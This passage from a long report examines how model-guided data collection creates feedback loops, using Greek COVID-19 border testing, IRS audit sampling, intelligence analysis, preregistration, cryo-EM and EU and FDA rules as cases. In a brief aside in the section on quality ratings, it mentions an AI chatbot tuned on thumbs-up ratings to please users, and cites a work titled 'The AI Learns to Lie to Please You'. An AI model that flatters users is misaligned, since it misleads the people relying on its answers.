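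*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extended the approach to applicants with different characteristics. In experiments that included credit and criminal justice data, the extended method produced larger gains for the decision-maker than rival methods did. The experiments did not measure the harm to people who are wrongly refused.

### Border testing in Greece

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened its borders with enough COVID-19 tests for fewer than one in five arriving travellers. The government first planned to choose travellers at random, but instead used a system nicknamed Eva. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues built Eva with Greek officials and scientists, and describe it in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*. Eva ran at all 40 points of entry from 6 August until the end of October and assigned about 5,400 tests a day in the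 peak season, according to *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, also by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues.

Travellers filled in a form at least 24 hours before they arrived. The software sorted them into types by country and sometimes region, estimated each type's infection rate from recent tests, and divided the day's tests among the types. Laboratories returned the results within two days, and the software used them to update its estimates.

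Like the combined rule for choosing recipes, Eva scored each type by its estimated infection rate and the uncertainty of that estimate. Testing only the types with the highest estimates could have missed a sudden outbreak among the others. Eva also accounted for the information expected from tests still at the laboratory, which reduced the need to explore the same types further.

Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers were infected, so small samples gave little information. Greek officials typically began to discuss stricter entry rules for a country when its travellers' infection rate passed 0.5%. By the rule of three, showing that a single country's rate is below that level takes 600 random tests, all negative, which is more than a tenth of a day's supply. Eva instead combined each traveller type's results with the pattern across other types, which gave steadier estimates from fewer tests.

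The researchers used inverse-probability weighting to estimate what random testing would have found. If half the travellers of one type were tested and 10 tested positive, about 20 of that type were infected. Random tests of a fifth of all arrivals would have caught about 4 of them.

| Period in 2020 | Average share of arrivals tested | Infections random testing would have found, compared with Eva | Eva's advantage |
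|---|---|---|---|
| August and September | 18% | 54% | 1.85 times as many |
| October | 31% | 73% | 1.36 times as many |

The advantage shrank in October because fewer people travelled and the tests covered a larger share of them. If a country can test everyone, targeting makes no difference.

In the peak season, Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as the researchers estimated for policies based on each country's reported cases, deaths or share of positive tests. Those public figures predicted infection among travellers without symptoms poorly. Models trained on them to identify countries above the 0.5% level had AUCs of 0.50 to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The researchers treated Eva's own estimates as correct in that comparison, so errors in them would have affected the result.

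Greece did not run random testing alongside Eva, so the people who built Eva had to estimate the gain. They published only relative figures, not the number of infections. Still, weighting suits this case better than most, because Eva chose travellers by type and the data include how many of each type were tested. The comparisons do not separate the value of exploration from the value of targeting.

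Eva stopped when the tourist season ended and Greece went back into lockdown. *Nature* published the results in September 2021 (Scimex, *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning*, 2021).

### Random tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long run separate audits for research and enforcement. Its operational audits target returns that probably understate the tax owed. Its National Research Program audits a random sample drawn from groups of taxpayers with different incomes and tax credits, and examiners check these returns almost line by line. The IRS uses the research audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay on time, and to train a score that helps select operational audits.

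Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) note in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the IRS keeps the results of operational audits out of the score's training data. The score therefore doesn't learn from the audits it prompts, which breaks the collection loop at retraining.

The researchers, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and measure the tax gap. They treated research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population because they knew the result of each one. In each simulated year, they used a selection rule to choose 600 returns from more than 10,000. For every rule, they chose returns at random in the first two years because results took a year to arrive. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

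| Selection rule | Extra tax found | Bias of the population estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits that changed the tax by less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 points | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 points | 36.5% |
| 10% random, model makes the estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5 points | 38.3% |
| 10% random, estimate uses only those audits | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4 points | 38.3% |
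| Chance of an audit rises with predicted risk | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5 points | 38.3% |

The greedy rule found the most money, but its estimates of average underpayment were consistently wrong. The estimates were also similar each time, so an agency would have little reason to doubt them. An error of 16.4% in the IRS's $278 billion estimate of underreporting by individuals would be about $46 billion.

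Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut the bias by more than half. Revenue fell by about 5%, which is within the simulation's margin of error. An estimate based only on the random audits is unbiased in theory, but it varied greatly because there were only 60 of them a year.

The researchers designed the last rule in the table, which groups returns by predicted risk, chooses the riskier groups more often and picks at random within each group. Every return has a known chance of an audit, so weights can correct the estimate. A minimum chance for each group keeps the weights from growing too large. The estimate was still less precise than one from a fully random sample, but the audits brought in more than three times as much money.

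Greedy selection did well on revenue partly because the data were so noisy that it explored by accident. A random sample could equally have included many of the tax returns it chose. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental exploration might not be enough in a larger population.

The real random sample has meanwhile shrunk, according to *Tax Gap*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS conducted about 45,000 research audits for tax year 2001, about 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2018. For 2019, it chose 4,000 returns with the old method and 4,000 with AI models, then dropped the old method before it could compare the results.

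The IRS picks 1,500 of the returns in the new sample at random from groups that the models help to define, so every return has a chance of being picked. It picks the other 2,500 because auditing them is likely to produce a large change in tax. Only the random part clearly represents all taxpayers. Other things being equal, cutting a sample from 14,000 returns to 1,500 roughly triples the margin of error.

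When the random sample shrinks, estimates for small groups lose the most precision. The research sample once included more than 2,500 returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500 a year. If an error appeared in none of 2,500 random returns, its rate would be below about 0.12%. With 500 returns, the limit would be 0.6%.

IRS officials told GAO that they are looking for ways to add operational audits to the estimates. That would provide far more data, but the IRS selected those returns because it suspected problems with them. Unless the agency can adjust for how it selected them, combining them with the random sample could bring back the bias that the sample was meant to avoid.

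By August 2025, the IRS had documented how it builds and runs the models, according to updates that accompany GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). But work on a process for validating them was on hold, and the plan for evaluating the new sampling method was incomplete. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the IRS research division had lost 63 employees who worked on AI full- or part-time. The agency's examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. With fewer examiners, each random audit uses a larger share of the agency's capacity.

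Random selection also cannot correct for what examiners miss. When the IRS adjusted for undetected amounts, its estimate of underreporting by individuals rose from $145 billion to $278 billion. In a pilot with returns showing incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems than the usual research examiners did.

### The burden on people nobody suspects

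In the tax simulation, more than half of the random audits put taxpayers through a detailed examination but changed their tax by less than $200. Research cited by Henderson and colleagues suggests that such audits can make people less willing to comply later. In Greece, travellers Eva chose had to isolate for 24 to 48 hours while they waited for a result.

Targeted checks burden innocent people too. Even under the greedy rule, 36.5% of audits led to little or no change in the tax. Making a tenth of the audits random raised this to 38.3%, or about 11 more fruitless audits out of 600. Random checks also spread the burden, whereas inspectors or police guided by a skewed model can return to the same people year after year.

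Random checks are more or less intrusive depending on what an organisation randomizes. A police department can send some patrols to randomly chosen streets without letting officers stop people at random. Residents see a patrol car, and the department gets some information about places its forecasts leave out.

Officials may also see exploration as wasteful. Bastani and colleagues designed Eva so that they could show Greek policymakers a range of plausible infection rates for each type of traveller. A type with a moderate estimate and a wide range might be much riskier than it seemed, which made the reason for testing it easy to explain.

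### Decisions that should not depend on a lottery

Random assignment is sometimes indefensible. A court that released defendants by coin toss would collect excellent data, but it would endanger the public and treat defendants unfairly. A cancer centre could not ethically withhold an effective treatment at random just to improve its predictions.

Exploration can involve less randomness than this. A hospital can test a few randomly chosen patients whom its model rates as low-risk, while never refusing a test to those rated high-risk. It can also randomize mainly near its threshold. If it tests everyone with a predicted risk of at least 8%, the costs and benefits of a test are almost equal for a patient at 7%, so deciding at random whether to test that patient does little harm.

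However, a hospital that randomizes only near the threshold learns nothing about patients far below it. A graded design also covers those patients, as these invented results for 10,000 patients illustrate.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Chance of a test | Tests | Ill patients found | Weighted estimate of all ill patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% or more | 500 | 100% | 500 | 75 | 75 |
| 6% to 8% | 500 | 50% | 250 | 18 | 36 |
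| 2% to 6% | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | 8 | 80 |
| Under 2% | 7,000 | 2% | 140 | 5 | 250 |

Just below the threshold, the model is about right, since 36 ill patients out of 500 is 7.2%. In the bottom row, five positive results suggest that 3.6% of patients are ill, rather than under 2%, and that this group contains more than half of all the ill patients. With so few results, the true number of ill patients in this group could be from about 80 to 570, so the hospital should test more of the group before it changes the model.

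If even this is unacceptable, an organisation may be able to use differences that already exist between its decision-makers. Researchers have done this with lenient judges and busy hospital shifts. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) sets out when such differences are enough to measure a model's error exactly and when they give only a range for it.

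### Rare events

Random sampling is least efficient when the target is rare. If 1 tax return in 10,000 uses a particular scheme, a random sample needs 100,000 returns to find about ten. Sampling more heavily from groups where the scheme is likely to be more common reduces that number, as long as the other groups keep some chance of selection.

Pooling can also reduce the number of laboratory tests needed to find rare events. Greece tested travellers' samples in groups of five, and laboratories retest the members of a group separately only if the combined sample is positive. With 2 infections per 1,000 travellers, about 1% of the groups are positive, so 5,000 travellers need only about 1,050 tests. The same number of travellers still have to give a sample and wait for the result.

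Ruling out a single hidden object is harder. If an adversary has concealed one weapons plant among 10,000 possible sites, a random sample of 300 sites has a 3% chance of including it. Inspectors would have to visit 9,500 sites for a 95% chance. Random checks can therefore show that secret plants are uncommon, but using them to show that there are none is impractical.

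## Organisational and legal safeguards

To run random checks, an organisation must choose the targets by lottery and fund visits that find nothing. It can also weaken a collection loop by changing who chooses the targets, or what they know when they choose. Some of these measures are decades old, but hardly anyone has tested them directly against such a loop.

### Evidence against each hypothesis

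Richards Heuer developed the analysis of competing hypotheses at the CIA to stop analysts from settling on the first plausible explanation and then gathering support for it. Analysts list the reasonable hypotheses and the evidence in a table and mark whether each item of evidence fits each hypothesis. They drop items that fit all the hypotheses equally well, then favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. They also check how much the conclusion depends on a few items and write down what future observations would change it.

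That last step affects the decision about what to collect. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* treats Heuer's method as a theory of how agencies should use limited collection resources, because seeking evidence includes gathering new intelligence as well as searching the files. Suppose analysts think trucks at an Iraqi depot are equally likely to be moving chemical or conventional weapons. The invented figures below show how much they could learn from looking for different kinds of evidence.

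| What analysts look for | Chance of seeing it if the weapons are chemical | Chance if they are conventional | Probability of chemical weapons if seen | Probability if not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tanker truck | 90% | 75% | 55% | 29% |
| A tanker spraying water in a fire drill | 5% | 40% | 11% | 61% |
| Decontamination equipment | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |

Another sighting of a tanker would barely change the odds, so satellite time would be better used to look for decontamination equipment. The analysts need to settle these figures before they look, because otherwise they can explain away a failure to find any as concealment.

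Experiments on the method have had discouraging results. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Lehner, Adelman and colleagues asked participants to work out what had caused an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The method reduced confirmation bias only among those with no professional experience of intelligence analysis.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts newly trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses with analysts who used no particular method. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts helped far more, cutting the average error by 61%. A companion paper (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reported that trained analysts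 skipped some of the steps. It found mixed evidence on confirmation bias, and the method may have made judgements less consistent.

These experiments count against using the method to weigh evidence already collected. They gave participants a fixed set of evidence, so they did not test whether the method leads analysts to request different intelligence, which is how it would weaken a collection loop. Averaging several analysts' judgements can make better use of the existing evidence, but does not fill the gaps in it.

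### Quality ratings instead of clicks

Software that selects reports for analysts can create a feedback loop if it learns from their clicks. Stray proposes that people rate a sample of its selections for analytic quality. Intelligence agencies' existing IC Rating Scale, which scores a report against the official standards for US intelligence analysis, could serve as a starting point.

An agency could compare the average ratings of two versions of the software before adopting one, and keep monitoring the ratings afterwards. It could also train a second model on the ratings to predict how people would rate a report, and use those predictions to rank new reports. Every analyst would then benefit from the ratings, even those whose own selections nobody had rated.

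YouTube and Facebook already use predicted survey answers in their rankings, so the technique works on a large scale. Their use of it does not prove that it keeps users' beliefs accurate, and Stray reports no trial with intelligence analysts.

The most obvious difficulty is the amount of labour that rating requires. If 100 analysts each open 30 reports a day and two skilled raters can each score 15, the ratings cover 1% of what the team reads. Stray leaves open whether the raters should be a special team or randomly chosen users, and which scale would suit them. Raters also have their own biases, so software that uses their feedback could become "as unbiased as a careful human analyst, but not better".

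The wording of the question matters too. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings shows the risk of measuring whether people liked an answer. A rater who scores reports one at a time may give every report about the shipyard a high mark without noticing that there are none about the port. Stray suggests that rating a whole set of reports, or a longer period of use, may be more informative. A rater could also score some of the reports that the software rejected, to find good ones it had missed. These ratings cannot reveal intelligence that the agency never collected, so they act mainly on the fast loop.

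### The history of each observation

Analysts misread the tanker trucks partly because some did not fully understand that satellite coverage had changed. A collection history would attach this information to the data. For each image, visit or test, it would record who requested it and why, whether a model's output prompted the request, which version of the model was in use, and what the search found, even if that was nothing. If the organisation used a lottery, the history would also record the chance of selection.

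People can correct for how data was collected before they use it to update their beliefs or train the next model. An analyst can divide the number of finds by the search effort, and a developer can weight the data or leave out cases that the model prompted. The US tax authority can keep targeted audits out of the data used to train its score only because it knows which audits were targeted.

Some of the best evidence comes from birdwatching. Volunteers who send their sightings to the eBird database can record how long they watched, how far they walked and whether they listed every species they identified. A complete list lets researchers distinguish species the observer did not find from those the observer did not bother to report. *Analytical guidelines to increase the value of community science data* (Johnston, Hochachka and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways to improve maps of where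 species live. The largest gains came from using complete lists and adjusting for the observers' effort.

A history contains only what people enter. A doctor who orders a test because a patient looks ill may choose "chest pain" from a menu, leaving the real reason unrecorded. People may also not know that a model influenced them. An inspector who had absorbed a model's bias, as participants did in Glickman and Sharot's experiments, would honestly record a visit as independent of the model.

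### Collectors who have not seen the model

An organisation can reserve part of its collection budget for people who have never seen the model's output. They choose their own targets and log them before anyone compares their results with those from the model-guided collection. This keeps the model from influencing how that part of the budget is spent.

Suppose inspectors make 100 visits a year to two districts, each with a violation rate of 10%. The model's users make 80 visits, all to district A, and an independent team divides the other 20 evenly between the districts. The team has a 35% chance of finding no violations in district B in the first year, but only a 4% chance of finding none in three years, so by then the organisation will almost certainly have evidence that B has violations too.

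The team's results are most useful if the organisation reports them separately. If it simply adds them to the main record, A's many visits will swamp them.

Unlike a lottery, an independent team can follow a tip or a hunch, which makes it more likely to find something rare. But its targets have no known chance of selection, so the organisation cannot weight its findings to estimate the overall rate. The team also needs its own sources. If it plans its visits from the city's old inspection records, it will tend to go where the model would have sent it.

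No field trial appears to have compared a collection loop with and without such a team. Independence alone may not be enough. In 1976, the CIA gave its files on Soviet strategic forces to a group of outside experts known as Team B, whose members already took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the agency did. They found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new kind of submarine detection system, and suggested that it might therefore have deployed one in secret. Team B only reviewed existing intelligence, so the episode does not show how a separate team would collect its own. It does show that a separate team can have its own self-confirming beliefs, and an agency would do better to pick people who disagree with one another.

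### Sampling plans fixed in advance

Scientists can limit a model's influence by deciding what to collect before they see any results. They write down which samples they will take, how many, when they will stop and how they will analyse the data. Many also register the plan publicly, so that others can check whether they followed it.

Even a simple experiment contains a small collection loop if the results so far determine whether researchers gather more data. Suppose a drug has no effect and researchers use a test that has a 5% chance of a false positive when run once, at the end. If they instead test after each fifth of the data and stop as soon as the result looks significant, the chance rises to about 14%. With ten tests, it is about 19%. Researchers can prevent this increase by fixing the stopping point in advance, or by planning early checks with a stricter standard for each.

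*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compares large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials in advance, only 2 did. Registration probably reduced the temptation to choose a flattering outcome afterwards, but other changes in medicine may have contributed. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of choosing what data to collect.

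If a chemist uses a model to choose a hundred recipes and registers the list, this prevents later drift, but it also prevents the laboratory from testing recipes the model missed or following up a surprising result. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing some experiments at random and fixing a rule, rather than a list, for choosing the rest.

### Two halves of the same data

In electron microscopy, researchers guard against a feedback loop within the analysis. Software aligns images to a reference, then uses their average as the reference for the next round, so noise can build up until it looks like real detail.

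To prevent this, researchers split the images at random into two halves and process each half separately. Noise should differ between the two resulting structures, while real features should appear in both. They then compare the structures at each level of detail, from coarse shapes to fine ones, and calculate a correlation, *c*. A standard formula turns this into an estimate of how well the combined structure matches the true one:

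estimated correlation with the true structure = √(2*c* / (1 + *c*))

Researchers commonly trust detail down to the level where *c* falls to 0.143, because the formula then gives 0.5. Scheres and Chen (2012), in *Prevention of overfitting in cryo-EM structure determination*, showed that processing the halves independently keeps the software from reinforcing noise.

The formula assumes that the two halves have nothing in common except the real structure. This assumption fails if the same network selects the particles for both, as in the simulations by Balanov and colleagues. Splitting the images before selection and using a different picking method for each half would be a stricter test, but two networks trained on similar proteins could still share a bias. Outside microscopy, randomly dividing a city's crime reports would likewise produce two matching maps, because the same patrols helped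 to produce both halves.

### The European rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act regulates feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. According to *Article 15*, a European Commission page that reproduces this part of the Act, developers of these systems must remove, or at least minimise, the risk that biased outputs will affect what the system later takes in. They must also address any remaining loops with suitable measures.

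Nobody has to comply with the feedback rule yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the delay law in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The wording of the feedback rule did not change.

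There are two possible exceptions. The original Act included a grace period for systems on the market before the requirements apply, and the amendments clarify its scope. A developer that has sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The recital that explains this does not mention retraining, so it is unclear whether new training data alone would count as a design change. The European Union also gave the Commission a new power to limit some requirements, including those in Article 15, for products covered by other safety laws that protect people at least as well.

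Whether the rule covers a collection loop depends on how courts and regulators read it. The text doesn't require the output to affect later input automatically. If investigators visit the families a benefits model flags, and the model then learns from what they find, the loop seems to fit the description, even though people made every decision. But a model may not count as one that "continues to learn" if developers retrain it once a year and release it as a new version, and the Act doesn't define the phrase. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems in these provisions and notes that they have received little attention.

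Article 10 of the Act partly fills this gap. It requires developers of high-risk systems to document how they collected their training data and to examine it for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs. These requirements also apply to newly trained versions. A developer who followed them carefully would need something like a history of how the data was collected.

Other articles require developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. They also require organisations that use these systems to make sure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. Neither duty requires anyone to search where the model doesn't direct them. Reminding staff about overreliance may also do little to prevent it, since people often fail to notice how far a model has influenced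 them.

An organisation may need data on ethnicity to find out whether a loop is steering investigators towards an ethnic group, but EU law normally restricts the use of such data. A new Article 4a in the amended AI Act allows developers and users of AI to process it in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The article mentions feedback from outputs to inputs but adds no duty to look for it beyond the existing duties for high-risk systems.

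Several loops in this field fall outside these rules. The Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which covers most intelligence work. It also exempts AI developed solely for scientific research. Its list of high-risk uses mainly concerns decisions about individuals. A forecast of which restaurants to inspect would generally not be on the list, and neither would many of the patrol maps that the ban on some predictive policing does not cover.

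### US guidance on updating medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles learning systems by reviewing the updates that manufacturers plan to make. A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer can instead get advance approval for a set of changes to its AI. Its plan describes the changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The current version of the guidance, issued in August 2025, keeps these three parts of the plan.

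The guidance covers both software that updates itself and models that people retrain. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the guidance is not binding. But once the FDA has approved a plan, a manufacturer can make the changes without a new application only if it follows that plan.

The 2024 text recommends that manufacturers explain how they will collect new data, whether they will sample at random, and what will trigger retraining. They should keep test data away from the development team and generally take it from different sites than the training data. They should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest one, and abandon a change that fails its tests.

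These steps could expose some feedback. Test data from hospitals that don't use the device would be free of its influence, and a comparison with the original could show a slow decline. The guidance also includes the question of whether errors in the recorded diagnosis might be related to the device's own errors, which could happen if doctors make the diagnosis after seeing its output. But its questions about data, retraining and testing don't directly cover whether the device influenced who got tested or treated.

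One example in the guidance is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. If staff respond to an alarm and keep the patient stable, the alarm can look false in the record. Ansari and colleagues simulated this same illusion. Retraining on such data could make the software less likely to sound an alarm for the kinds of patients it had helped most. The example describes the improvement in false alarms that would allow the update to go ahead, but not how to handle alarms that led to successful treatment.

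In late 2024, Healthcare Dive quoted an FDA official as saying that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI devices, so people still had a chance to check each update before it reached patients, if they knew what to look for. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use, including monitoring after they reach hospitals. MedTech Dive reports that the agency plans to finalise this guidance, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI guidance among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

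The guidance on updates covers people's decisions about what data to collect only when a manufacturer organises the collection, for example through a study that tests every eligible patient. If the manufacturer instead retrains on ordinary hospital records, the data depend on which patients doctors chose to test. The manufacturer can ask the hospital to record whether an alert prompted each test, but the guidance is addressed to manufacturers and does not require the hospital to do so.
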